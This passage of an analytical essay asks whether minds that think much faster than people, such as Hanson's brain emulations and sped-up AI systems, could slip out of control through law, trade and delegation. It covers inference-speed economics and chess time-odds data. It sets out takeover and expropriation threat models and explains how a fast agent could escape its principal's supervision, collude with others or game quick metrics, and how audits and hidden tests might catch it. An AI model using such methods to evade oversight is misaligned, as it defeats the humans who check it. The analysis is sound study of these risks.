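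Better tools may save more time in the long run. The first human genome took about thirteen years to sequence, and a laboratory can now sequence one in a day, several thousand times faster. A fast mind could design tools like that much sooner than people did, but it would still have to build the first of them at the pace existing equipment allows. Some processes also have limits that better equipment does not remove. The gut bacterium *E. coli* takes about twenty minutes to divide under good conditions, which is about two weeks of thinking time for a mind at k = 1,000.

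A fast mind could also keep to work where p is close to 1, such as mathematics, where AI has recently solved some of the most famous open problems. p is nearly as high for writing software, trading shares and breaking into computers, and trading and break-ins can bring a good deal of power without new experiments. This is the best of the replies because it does not require the fast mind to overcome the physical world's limits on speed. But money and passwords eventually have to be turned into land, machines or obedience, and most of those still come at human speed.

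Kelly's objection also concerns how soon a fast mind gets results, but power depends on whether it gets them first. Suppose two laboratories are after the same weapon, and half the work is thinking. The human laboratory needs ten years, and the one with minds at k = 1,000 needs about five. The faster laboratory has lost nearly all the benefit of its speed, but it still has the weapon to itself for five years. Its rivals' best hope is that five years of building and testing will be hard to hide, giving them time to respond.

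## The case that law, trade and delegation would keep fast minds in check

A five-year lead on a weapon gives its owners power over others only if they are willing to use it. Supporters of the third view think fast minds would usually have better ways to get what they want. If fast minds live under the same laws as slow people, trade with them and often work for them, their speed could make slow people richer without leaving them at anyone's mercy.

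### Humans as retirees

Hanson worked this out for a whole society in *The Age of Em* (2016). In his scenario, emulations can do almost any job a human can and cost less, so all the humans lose their jobs, as he told The Jim Rutt Show. The typical emulation runs at about k = 1,000, and managers run fast so that each can coordinate more workers. Emulations crowd into a few hot, dense cities. They work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, for wages not far above the cost of their hardware. Humans live comfortably on the margins, on income from their investments.

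Humans could live off their property because they start out owning all the land, shares and patents from which the new economy grows. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that modest savings and secure property rights could keep many people's descendants alive among much richer neighbours. The difficulty is keeping those rights secure, since a city of fast workers on low wages might not go on paying rent to slow people who do nothing.

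Hanson compares humans in a world of emulations to retired people today. Workers could easily overpower pensioners and take their houses. They don't, partly because their parents and former colleagues are among the pensioners, and partly because doing so would weaken the legal and financial system that protects their own houses. Emulations would be in much the same position if they used the same courts, banks and contracts as humans. If a judge ruled that a human's deed to a building no longer counted, the emulation who owned the building next door could lose its protection too, because it has the same kind of deed in the same land registry and may well have bought the building from a human.

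Competition among emulations would also help keep them in check. A group that wanted to seize human property would need enough allies to defeat everyone who might defend the law, and anyone it approached could report it to police who thought just as fast.

In *The case for AI property rights*, guive argues that if a coalition of AI systems robbed humans, each member would then have to worry about being robbed next. Even the safe ones would find little to buy, because others would stop working and investing. guive's example is Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion of wealth outside federal property. The other forty-nine states have more than enough votes to amend the constitution and take that wealth, but they leave it alone.

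Perhaps the best reason for fast emulations not to help rob the slow is that they expect to become slow themselves, so they would be undermining their own retirement. Hanson expects them to retire to cheap, slow hardware after a few subjective centuries, when their ageing minds can no longer compete with younger ones. They would then depend on the wider society's stability, just as humans do.

Hanson therefore relies on law more than on good intentions. The philosopher David Chalmers has described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems, and any systems those create, will always have benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson says it is far easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. Such contracts have the advantage that the two sides don't have to want the same things, but they need somebody strong enough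 to enforce them.

### Hiring a fast mind

A slow person in Hanson's world could hire fast minds to keep up with events for them, just as people who can't follow a merger agreement hire a lawyer and people who can't follow the bond market hire a fund manager. If a human's lawyer runs as fast as the other side's, neither side has a speed advantage in the negotiation, though the human is still slower than their own lawyer.

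Economists have studied this kind of relationship for decades as the principal-agent problem. A principal hires an agent who knows more about the job and may want something different. Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that this difference in knowledge matters both before and after the work. A job candidate knows better than the employer how competent they are, and the employer may later struggle to tell whether they did the job well. Supervision helps, but it takes time and money, and a principal who checks everything loses the benefit of delegating.

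A speed gap makes supervision much harder. Suppose a fund manager at k = 1,000 works for a human client who spends an hour a week reading reports whose contents the manager chooses. The manager lives through 7,000 days, or about 19 years, in that week. The client can read perhaps 15,000 words in the hour, or about two words for each of the manager's days.

Waiting half a minute for the client's instructions also takes up more than eight hours of the manager's time. The law already makes some allowance for agents who can't reach their principals. Kolt notes that an agent can usually appoint subagents without the principal's consent only in an emergency or other unforeseen situation, when the two cannot communicate. Almost every urgent decision would resemble such a situation for an agent at k = 1,000.

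Hanson doubts that smarter agents would ruin their principals. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he replies to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who fears that AI systems will pursue whatever is easiest to measure until people lose control. Hanson points out that the large economic literature on agency has not found smarter agents to be worse, all else equal. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and even these agents collect only modest "agency rents". These rents are the extra an agent earns because the principal can't see everything it knows and does. Hanson expects them to grow roughly in line with the value of the work.

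Even if rents grew faster than that, hiring a fast agent could still pay. Suppose a human manager makes $100 and keeps $10, leaving the client with $90. A fast manager who makes $300 and keeps half leaves the client with $150, so the client should choose the fast one. But the fast manager earns fifteen times what the human did, while the client's income has less than doubled. Clients who made that choice every year would grow richer, but their agents would grow richer faster, and relative wealth matters in a conflict. The example also assumes that the manager can take only the profits, whereas a manager who controls the accounts can take the savings too.

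Hanson's list of what makes agency harder suggests that speed could be a problem even if intelligence is not. The list includes hidden actions, impatience and agents who can easily coordinate. An agent that thinks a thousand times faster than its client can do more out of sight, experiences every wait as a thousand times longer, and can confer with other agents for three days in about four minutes of the client's time. Agency is also harder when agents are unique, but this item favours the client, because an employer who could order another copy of a good manager would not have to put up with a greedy one.

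Hanson asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help managing a kingdom. He suspects that the child would do better with more capable agents. In English history, such agents have both protected and overthrown child kings. Henry III became king at nine, and his regent, William Marshal, saved the throne from an invading French prince. Edward V became king at twelve, and within three months his uncle and protector had made himself Richard III. Richard didn't need to be cleverer than Marshal to do this, because he had first arrested or executed the other men who might have defended the boy.

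### Rivals, bonuses and audits

The obvious precaution is to hire more than one agent and give them reasons to watch each other. A client could pay one firm to manage a fund and pay a second firm a bonus for each mistake it finds in the first firm's work. The two firms should not employ copies of the same person. Hanson expects all the copies of one person, which he calls a clan, to trust each other more than family members do now, so they would make poor auditors of one another.

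Tying a fast mind's pay to results is hard. Hanson expects emulations to use more performance pay and keep longer track records, and money should motivate them because they are people. But many results arrive in calendar time, and a manager at k = 1,000 waits a thousand subjective years for an annual bonus. The client therefore has to reward something that shows up sooner, and quick measures are easier to manipulate. Christiano worries about this when he imagines investors whose advisers only make them feel that their money is having an effect.

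AI systems that do not copy a brain pose a further difficulty because, as Kolt points out, they may not care about money at all, which would make bonuses and fines useless. A developer could try to build a system that does care about its own wealth, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law is supposed to control.

Audits by other fast minds look more promising, and Hanson describes a clever way to do them. Each side puts a temporary copy of itself into a sealed computer, a "safe", where the two copies can discuss secrets freely. The only output is a single bit, yes or no. One emulation can use this to show another that the other would agree if it knew all the facts. This would suit a slow client, because one bit can be read almost instantly. But the client needs a copy to send, and the first scans would destroy the brain, so a living human would at first have to send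 and trust a copy of somebody else.

He also expects emulations to agree to occasional tests in simulations that they cannot tell from reality. An agent with a chance to empty a client's account would have to consider that the account might be fake. Such tests could work even for a very slow client, because the client needs to know only whether the agent took the money.

Auditors are agents too. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the same analysis to AI agents that deal with other AI agents, and finds that they also have unequal information and may have conflicting goals. Adding auditors still helps if a thief has to corrupt all of them. But delegation cannot replace the law, because a client who catches a thief needs a court willing to rule against someone richer and a thousand times faster.

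### Caplan's objection

Bryan Caplan, in his Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, thinks that the law would not restrain emulations for long. He grants that humans would have a wonderful life in Hanson's world as described, and that robots would dominate them no more than staff dominate shareholders. But emulations would live through millennia in one human year. Caplan calculates that if each generation of emulations had even a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%.

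In a shorter Econlib post, he adds that the risk would probably rise because, within a few of their own generations, emulations would have a separate identity and their own social networks. They would also vastly outnumber the humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing. Forum commenters have asked how anyone expects to cash out an investment from a society that has had centuries to decide not to pay.

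A mind running at k = 1,000 experiences two hundred years in 73 days, and some human promises have lasted two hundred years. Benjamin Franklin died in 1790 and left money to Boston and Philadelphia on terms that ran for that long, and both cities received the final payments in the 1990s. Other long-term promises have failed, as customers of Russian insurance companies discovered after the revolution.

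In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees. He expected the age of emulations to last only a year or two of calendar time, and said he knew little about what might follow. Caplan replied on Econlib that a year was long enough for his argument to work, and asked Hanson to say whether it was wrong and why. Hanson's later summary, *Caplan Debate Status*, covers growth, docility and slavery but does not answer that question.

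Hanson could have answered part of Caplan's objection. Caplan's figure assumes about a hundred generations a year, but if emulations stay competitive for a few subjective centuries, a year at k = 1,000 contains only a handful. The 0.5% is also just an illustration. More importantly, the calculation treats confiscation as a random event that must happen eventually. If emulations keep the law because they would lose more than they gained by breaking it, extra time alone doesn't give them a reason to break it. But a thousand years of history contains wars, financial crises and new ideas about who deserves what, and any of these could change how much they would lose. Hanson accepts that instability in the emulations' civilisation would limit how long slow retirees could expect to live.

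Caplan doesn't expect a massacre, because he thinks employers would copy the most docile workaholics they could find. According to *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he expects humans to hold all the wealth and emulations to own nothing. Hanson replies that extreme docility isn't especially productive, and that men who worked 68 to 75 hours a week in the early nineteenth century were still recognisably human. Caplan's scenario would be safe for humans only while the docility lasted, because workers who own nothing have little to lose if property law collapses.

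### What the case needs

Hanson's argument therefore depends on fast minds having property of their own, under the same law as everyone else. Salib and Goldstein (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI systems in general. They argue that under today's law, humans and AIs would probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations already can, so that AIs would have something to lose in a war.

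Trade gives weaker protection than law, because it protects people only while they have something to sell. In Hanson's world, humans have no useful labour to sell. They can only charge for the use of their property, which others could steal instead.

Shared law is not enough to protect people whom the powerful want to rob and can easily tell apart from everyone else. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The state went on giving the land to white settlers by lottery, and a few years later federal troops drove the Cherokee out. The settlers did not conclude that their own farms would be taken next, because everyone could see who was Cherokee. guive's example of Alaskans is a little too comforting, because they are harder to single out from other Americans.

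Humans and emulations would be very easy to tell apart, so humans would be safer if their property were hard to separate from everyone else's. For example, they could keep their savings in the same funds as retired emulations. A law that confiscated the savings of the slow would then hurt millions of former fast workers, whose friends and copies still ran the city.

The case also depends on there being many independent fast minds, and there may be fewer of these than there are fast minds in total. Hanson predicts that most wages would go to about a thousand clans. If each clan acted as a unit, a plot against humans would need the agreement of a few hundred clans instead of billions of individuals, and any warning would have to come from a clan that refused to join. At k = 1,000, the clans' leaders could negotiate for a subjective year in under nine hours, while most of the humans concerned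 were asleep.

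## How fast emulated humans and AI systems can run

Most of the examples so far, including the clan leaders who negotiate for a year overnight, assume k = 1,000. For emulations, that figure is based on estimates, because nobody has built one. The speed of language models can be measured, but interpreting the measurements is harder.

### Why clock rates mislead

The usual argument for huge speedups compares how fast neurons fire with how fast processors run. A neuron can fire about 200 times a second. An ordinary processor runs at about 2 GHz, or 2 billion cycles a second, which is 10 million times faster. In the essay *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, the engineer Keith Henson reasons this way, giving the brain an equivalent clock rate of about 200 Hz and concluding that an uploaded human could run a million times faster on only moderately fast hardware.

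But a neuron does far more when it fires than a processor core does in one cycle, which is little more than adding or multiplying a few numbers. The neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses, each with its own strength and timing, and a program has to imitate all of that to calculate whether the neuron fires. The speedup therefore depends on how many cycles the program needs to do this.

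In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates how fast an emulated brain could run. A real neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest known circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second, roughly ten billion times faster. If a program could compute each neuron firing within 10,000 circuit cycles, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain.

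An ordinary 2 GHz processor is much slower. It takes 5 microseconds to run 10,000 cycles, which gives a speedup of 4,000, but only if each of the brain's 86 billion neurons has its own processor. If each processor had to simulate 4,000 neurons in turn, the emulation would run at human speed.

Signal delays also limit speed. Signals move along nerve fibres at 0.5 to 120 metres per second and through circuit boards at about half the speed of light, at least a million times faster. That would allow an enormous speedup in a computer the size of a brain, but today's large computers fill halls. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, takes about one microsecond as the shortest practical delay for a message between neighbouring chips. An emulation whose chips had to exchange signals once per simulated millisecond could not exceed a speedup of k = 1,000 on such links, so a millionfold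 speedup would need a machine designed for the purpose. The limit would be below 1,000 if messages had to cross several chips.

Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, either. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) repeat a 2008 estimate that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second. They also mention that xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 chips, could in theory perform 10^20. Colossus therefore has enough raw computing power to run one person at k = 100,000 if the low estimate is right, but would need about three centuries to run one subjective second if the high estimate is right.

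### What speed would cost

Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to about a million times it. The brain does its work in billions of places at once, using parts much slower than electronics, so an owner can double an emulation's speed by using about twice as many processors. Above a million times human speed, he thinks the cost would rise more than proportionally, growing without limit as the speed approached some maximum, perhaps a billion times human speed.

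When cost is proportional to speed, a subjective hour costs the same at any speed. An emulation at k = 1,000 needs a thousand times as much hardware as one at human speed, but for only a thousandth of the time. The owner could spend the same money on a thousand copies at human speed. Each calendar hour costs a thousand times as much, though. Hanson cited this expense against Henson, who thought that emulations would run as fast as physically possible because intelligence is sexy. *Henson On Ems* replies that spending money like a billionaire is also sexy, but most people don't do it because they can't afford to.

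A single chip wastes more energy the faster its clock runs, so speeding it up a thousandfold would cost much more than a thousand times as much. Hanson's emulation, however, gains speed mostly from having more chips. Communication between those chips is a larger problem. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the links between chips are already the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating a mammal's brain, and adding chips adds messages. It is fairly plausible that cost stays proportional to speed up to k = 1,000, but much less plausible up to a million.

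Speed also has a practical lower limit. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains that an emulation at half speed needs half the computing power but just as much memory, so slowing down stops saving money once memory is the main expense. Hanson's middle estimate for this point was a ten-billionth of human speed. A mind running at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. An emulation that lost a power struggle could therefore stay alive very cheaply, in a sense, but its thinking would almost stop.

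### Why bosses would run fastest

If cost does not determine how fast emulations run, demand will. Hanson expects the first emulations to run near human speed and most later ones to move early on to a faster common speed. *Variations*, another chapter of his book, puts that speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed.

Hanson bases this estimate on career length and signal delay. His economy doubles every month or so, and a worker whose career spanned many doublings would see their job change beyond recognition before they retired. At k = 1,000, a month lasts about 83 subjective years, so a career fits inside one doubling. But an emulation that ran much faster could not talk easily to others in the same city. Hanson says two emulations can meet naturally in virtual reality only if the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time, which at k = 1,000 means being within about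 15 kilometres of each other. Light covers the 30-kilometre round trip in a ten-thousandth of a second, which is a tenth of a second to them. At k = 1,000,000, the limit would be 15 metres. Since a growing economy builds larger cities, he thinks typical speeds might slowly fall.

Emulations who often talk to one another would want to run at the same speed, so speeds would cluster at a few standard values, each about eight times the last. A slower emulation could attend a faster one's meeting by temporarily moving to faster hardware. Some would have reasons to run at other speeds. A crane operator would only need to run fast enough to control the crane. An emulation whose employer disliked absences might sleep at eight times its working speed and return to work in an hour.

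Bosses would run fastest, for three reasons. When one person negotiates or argues for a whole firm, the firm gains a lot if that person can out-think the other side. Speed also helps when a project is racing against a rival. Most importantly, a fast mind reduces the need for meetings. A large organisation splits its management among many people, who then spend much of their time telling one another what they are doing. Hanson thought it would be tempting to give the top thousand management jobs to a single very fast emulation, even though it would be less expert at each job and would lose time switching between them. Such a boss could become rich enough to own much of the firm, and front-line managers might all report to it in person, speeding up for the meeting.

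Very few people in an organisation of this kind could object to an order. Hanson expects minds to decline after a few subjective centuries, and at k = 8,000 three centuries pass in about two weeks. The organisation would therefore have to replace its all-powerful boss about twice a month, presumably with a younger copy that had not lived through any of the decisions it inherited.

### One token after another

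A language model's speed has different limits from an emulated human's, because the model doesn't imitate neurons. It produces text in pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. At each step, a computer passes the text so far through every layer of the model to get a probability for each possible next token. The computer picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

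A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so running more copies of the model does not finish a long answer sooner. Engineers can speed this up a little by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large one check them together. But a model can read a long contract much faster than it could write one, because all the input tokens are available from the start and the computer can process them in parallel.

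Erdil works out how fast the chain can go. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, from memory. If there are N parameters of p bytes each and the chip can read B bytes per second, a token takes at least

p × N ÷ B

seconds. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters of two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so each token would take 42 milliseconds, which is 24 tokens per second. (One H100 cannot actually hold 140 gigabytes, but the sum shows the scale.) A chip with faster arithmetic would make no difference, because the arithmetic finishes first and then waits for the memory.

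Companies make this affordable by serving many users together in a batch. Once the chip has fetched a parameter, it can use it for every conversation in the batch. On an H100, about 300 users can share each read before the arithmetic takes longer than the read. With only 30 users, answers arrive no sooner and each token costs ten times as much.

To go faster, a company can split the model among several chips, each of which reads only its own share. But the chips then have to combine their results about four times in every layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so that makes 320 exchanges per token, and each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. Erdil's simplest version of the model puts the delay at roughly 2 × (√n − 1) microseconds for n chips. With the H100's figures it gives these results:

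| Chips | Reading memory | Waiting for other chips | Tokens per second | Chip time per token, relative to one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 ms | 0 ms | 24 | 1 |
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | 156 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 236 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 | 15 |

The first few chips add a lot of speed for little money. Going from 8 chips to 26 more than doubles the cost per token but cuts the time per token by only about a third. Beyond that, adding chips makes the language model slower as well as more expensive, so speed has a limit even for a customer who doesn't care about cost. These estimates are crude but not far off. The fastest provider of Llama 3 70B on Nvidia chips that Erdil cites reached about 150 tokens per second.

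Speed is even more expensive in long conversations. The chips must also read the stored record of each user's conversation, which the users in a batch cannot share, so a company that wants fast answers has to serve fewer users at a time.

### Speed for sale

AI companies now sell the same model at several speeds. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from some Claude models, with no change in their abilities, although it does little to shorten the wait for the first token. The service cost six times the normal price when it launched in February 2026 (Willison, 2026). By August, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offered GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times normal speed for $40 per million output tokens. That was twice the standard price listed soon afterwards in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI promised more than 80 tokens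 per second 99% of the time.

Different hardware can increase speed much more. Cerebras makes chips the size of a dinner plate, each with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, so the model's parameters don't have to be fetched from external memory for every token. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports a speed of up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol on these chips. That is 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which implies about 68 tokens per second for Fable 5. Nvidia's chips have partly kept up. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that the ultrafast version of OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra generates tokens up to 8 times faster than the standard version.

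A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 750 tokens per second is about 560 words per second. People speak at two or three words per second. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore produces words about 225 times as fast as people speak, but this ratio doesn't establish that it thinks at k = 225.

Tokens per second is an imperfect measure of speed because models need very different numbers of tokens for the same job. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of coding tasks and scored slightly higher. If both produced 100 tokens per second, Astra would finish in about a third of the time, even though their speedups measured in tokens would be equal. Comparing models with people is harder still, because most of what a brain does never turns into words. For example, a chess player might think for ten minutes before moving a bishop,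 a move that takes perhaps three tokens to write down.

Time to finish a task is a better measure than token speed, and it shows smaller gains. Er reports that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips took 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. Sol therefore finished about 7 times faster, although its advantage in token speed was 11-fold. On GDPval, a test of professional tasks such as writing legal briefs and building financial models, the fast version of Sol finished 5.6 times faster than the ordinary one. These are a vendor's tests of its own product, but the vendor has no reason to understate the gains.

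Amdahl's law accounts for some of the loss. An AI agent writes code, runs it, looks at the result and tries again, and generating tokens faster doesn't make the code run faster. If an hour's work is half writing and half waiting for tests, an 8-fold increase in token speed cuts it to 34 minutes.

Compared with people, models are fastest at paperwork. When GDPval came out in 2025, a typical task took professionals about seven hours. By OpenAI's count, models finished roughly a hundred times faster, excluding the time people then spent checking and correcting the work. Models are much slower when they have to operate software on a screen as a person would. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this kind of work, down from about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is not obviously faster than a competent office worker. The same system may therefore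 have a k in the hundreds when drafting a contract but close to 1 when filing it.

### The state of brain emulation

Emulations are much further off. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which gives the same outputs as a brain for the same internal reasons, from a simulation, which only gives the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might write just like them. But if it were asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would either remember or say that it didn't.

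Among animals with complex brains, emulation is furthest along for the fruit fly. Researchers have mapped the roughly 140,000 neurons in its brain and the more than 50 million connections between them, which took 33 person-years of checking by hand. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model with one adjustable number, the strength of a typical connection. They tested the model against 164 experimental results, mostly on feeding and grooming, and its predictions matched 91% of them.

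In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, connected a replica of the fly's brain to a simulated body that walks and grooms its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) attributes 91% accuracy to this fly as well, though the figure appears to belong to the earlier model. It also reports that the fly cannot form memories. Such a mind would gain almost nothing from a speedup, because however much subjective time it had, it couldn't build on what it had worked out a minute earlier.

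Human brains are far larger, and the obstacles go beyond size:

- The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to trace its wiring is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole.
- Nobody has recorded every spike from nearly all of an animal's neurons at once, in any species, so modellers often have to guess how a neuron behaves from its shape.
- One group has run a network on the scale of a human brain, using 14,000 graphics chips, but its neurons were highly simplified and its wiring did not come from a real person.

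Mapping a brain is also very expensive. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* quotes a 2023 estimate that mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. Recent work on young zebrafish has cost about $100 per neuron, a rate that would put a human brain at $8.6 trillion. However, most of the expense is checking, and AI has already taken over much of the tracing, so the price could fall quickly.

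The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "a few decades away". The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a newer project, announced in November, to train a model of the human brain on five years' worth of data. Some scientists doubt that the project is feasible or useful. A model trained to match recordings would probably count as a simulation anyway.

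Hanson instead expected emulations to arrive before human-level AI. He had asked AI researchers how far their field had come towards human ability in the past twenty years, and their typical answer of 5–10% implied another two to four centuries. On The Jim Rutt Show, he defended an estimate of about one century for emulations. His host replied that if AI came first, there would be little point in emulating anybody, since human minds have tiny working memories and unreliable recall. Hanson answered that his scenario would still apply to any jobs that emulations did better. That is a fair reply, but after recent progress in AI, there seem to be considerably fewer such jobs than there did then.

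### Two kinds of fast mind

For now, the fast minds that matter are AI systems owned by companies, which decide who can rent their best models and at what speed. In August, Cerebras and OpenAI opened the 750-token service to select customers. By October, the ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra was on general sale to developers. A trading firm can gain from a few weeks' head start, but it loses that advantage once its rivals can rent the same speed. The company that develops a model keeps an advantage for longer because it can use the model before anyone else knows it exists.

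An emulation might own itself but still depend on the owner of its hardware, which it would have to rent. Hanson expects this rent to make up about half of the emulation's running costs, with energy and cooling making up the rest. Like a human landlord, the hardware's owner could raise the rent or evict the emulation, but could also slow it from k = 1,000 to k = 1 during a rent dispute.

Emulated humans and AI systems would start with different motives. An emulation would have the affections, ambitions and grudges of the person whose brain it copied, so people who had known that person could predict its behaviour fairly well. An AI system's behaviour comes from training, and its developers have to test it to find out how it behaves. If it has no goals of its own, its speed adds to the power of whoever gives it instructions. If it does have goals, they would be harder to guess than an emulation's,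 because nobody has known the system the way people knew the person who was copied.

An emulation would also have a stronger legal claim to property than an AI system, since it could claim to be the person who owned a house before the scan. A judge might rule that the scan had killed that person, in which case the house would go to the heirs and the emulation would own nothing. If the judge instead ruled that the owner had survived, a second copy could make an equally good claim. An AI system has no earlier life on which to base a claim, so it could own property only if lawmakers allowed it, as Salib and Goldstein propose.

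AI systems are probably easier to copy than emulated humans. Llama 3 70B's 140 gigabytes would take a little over two minutes to send over a link that carries a gigabyte per second. The lowest of the 2008 estimates for storing a human brain is about 625 terabytes, which would take a week on the same link, or 20 years for a colleague running at k = 1,000. In both cases, the hardware needed to run the copy is likely to be the real limit.

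Hanson expects most emulations to fear "mind-theft", because a thief who copied one could enslave the copy or torture it for its secrets. He thinks low wages would remove most of the profit from slavery, but they would not protect an emulation who knew something valuable.

### Whose side would fast emulations take?

Some people hope emulations would help humans cope with fast AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers whether they could increase the amount of trusted human thinking available during a critical period. An emulated auditor running at k = 1,000 could read an AI system's output as fast as most models now write it, and would presumably want humanity to survive. For this plan to work, emulations would have to stay loyal. They would also have to arrive in time, which looks unlikely without a lot of help from AI.

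Emulations would be most loyal to humans at the beginning, when they would run at about human speed and have human spouses, children and decades of memories of having a body. Once most of them ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would soon have the separate identity and social networks that Caplan warned about. Hanson expects speed to become a mark of status, with emulations clustering around certain speeds and each cluster forming a class. If each cluster is eight times as fast as the one below it, ordinary humans would be more than three classes below a typical emulated worker.

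Who is scanned also matters. Early scans would destroy the brain, so the volunteers would be people willing to give up their bodies. Employers would make most of their copies from the few hundred who worked best. Neither willingness to be scanned nor productivity selects for fondness towards biological humans. An organisation that wanted loyal emulations would have to select for loyalty and pay for the hardware itself, while competing with firms that had selected for output.

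It could also stop its emulations from drifting too far from human life by restarting them every week from a copy saved soon after the scan. At k = 1,000, none would then be more than about 19 subjective years away from that life. But each restart would erase their memories of everything they had learned and everyone they had met since the scan, and any who found out about the policy would have good reason to turn against the people behind it. Hanson expects emulations to regard ending a copy after an hour as something like forgetting that hour, but few people would feel that way about losing 19 years.

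## How much extra thinking time improves decisions

How much a mind gains from extra subjective time depends on what it can do with that time. Vinge gives the extreme example of a dog's mind running very fast. At a speedup of k = 1,000, the dog would live a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. By the end it would presumably know its surroundings very well but still have no human insights. Vinge adds that a dog's mind might do better if someone "cleverly rewired" it before speeding it up.

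Speed multiplies what a mind can already do, so a dog that can't do algebra still couldn't do it if it thought faster. People are harder to judge, because someone who can't follow a proof today may be able to after five years of study. Extra time can therefore be useless, but how much it helps a mind that can make some progress has to be measured by giving the same mind more time for the same task and comparing the results, as chess players have done for decades.

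### Rating points per doubling

Chess uses Elo ratings, on which a good club player has about 1600 points, a master 2200 and a world champion 2800. If one player is rated Δ points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Suppose each doubling of thinking time adds 50 points. A speedup of k = 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings, so it adds 500 points, and the formula gives an expected score of about 95% against an equally good player at normal speed.

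The 50 is only an assumption, and measured figures vary a lot. Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* describes a 2016 experiment in which Andreas Strangmüller had the chess program Komodo 9.3 play itself, with one side getting twice as much time. He ran 3,000 games at each of eight time limits. Doubling the time was worth 144 points when the side with less time had 10 seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move, but only 51 when it had 21 minutes plus about 13 seconds per move. The side with less time rarely won at any limit, but it drew 49% of the shortest games and 77% of the longest.

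For people, the best figures come from the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, who rates the quality of chess players' moves by comparing them with a strong program's choices. In *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (2025), he compares faster games with standard ones, which give each player about 150 minutes for 60 moves. Quality of play is 240 rating points lower in 25-minute games and 575 points lower in 5-minute games. Each doubling of time therefore adds 144 points between 5 and 25 minutes, and 93 points between 25 and 150 minutes. His earlier blog post, *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018), gives a loss of 280–290 points for 25-minute games, which would raise the gain per doubling between 25 and 150 minutes to about 110 points.

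Very strong programs gain less from extra thinking time than weaker ones. *time odds matches*, a 2021 study of 35,750 computer chess games, found that each doubling of thinking time gave Stockfish 14, then the strongest program in the test, between 15 and 38 points. Fruit 2.1, about a thousand points weaker, gained 112 to 124.

| Player | Thinking time | Points per doubling | Expected score after ten doublings at this rate |
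|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo 9.3 | 10 to 20 seconds per game | 144 | over 99.9% |
| Komodo 9.3 | 21 to 43 minutes per game | 51 | 95% |
| People | 5 to 25 minutes per game | 144 | over 99.9% |
| People | 25 to 150 minutes per game | 93 | 99.5% |
| Stockfish 14 | 1 to 2 seconds per move | 38 | 90% |
| Stockfish 14 | 8 to 16 seconds per move | 24 | 80% |

The figures in the last column are too high, because each doubling of thinking time adds less than the one before. Komodo's gains shrank by an average of about 14% per doubling. If that continued, ten more doublings beyond a 43-minute game would add about 250 points, for an expected score of about 80%. Regan's two figures for people imply a similar decline of about 16% per doubling. If that decline continued, a person at k = 1,000 in a standard game would gain roughly 340 points and score 88%. This extrapolates a long way from two figures, to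 a player with 2,500 hours to think about one game.

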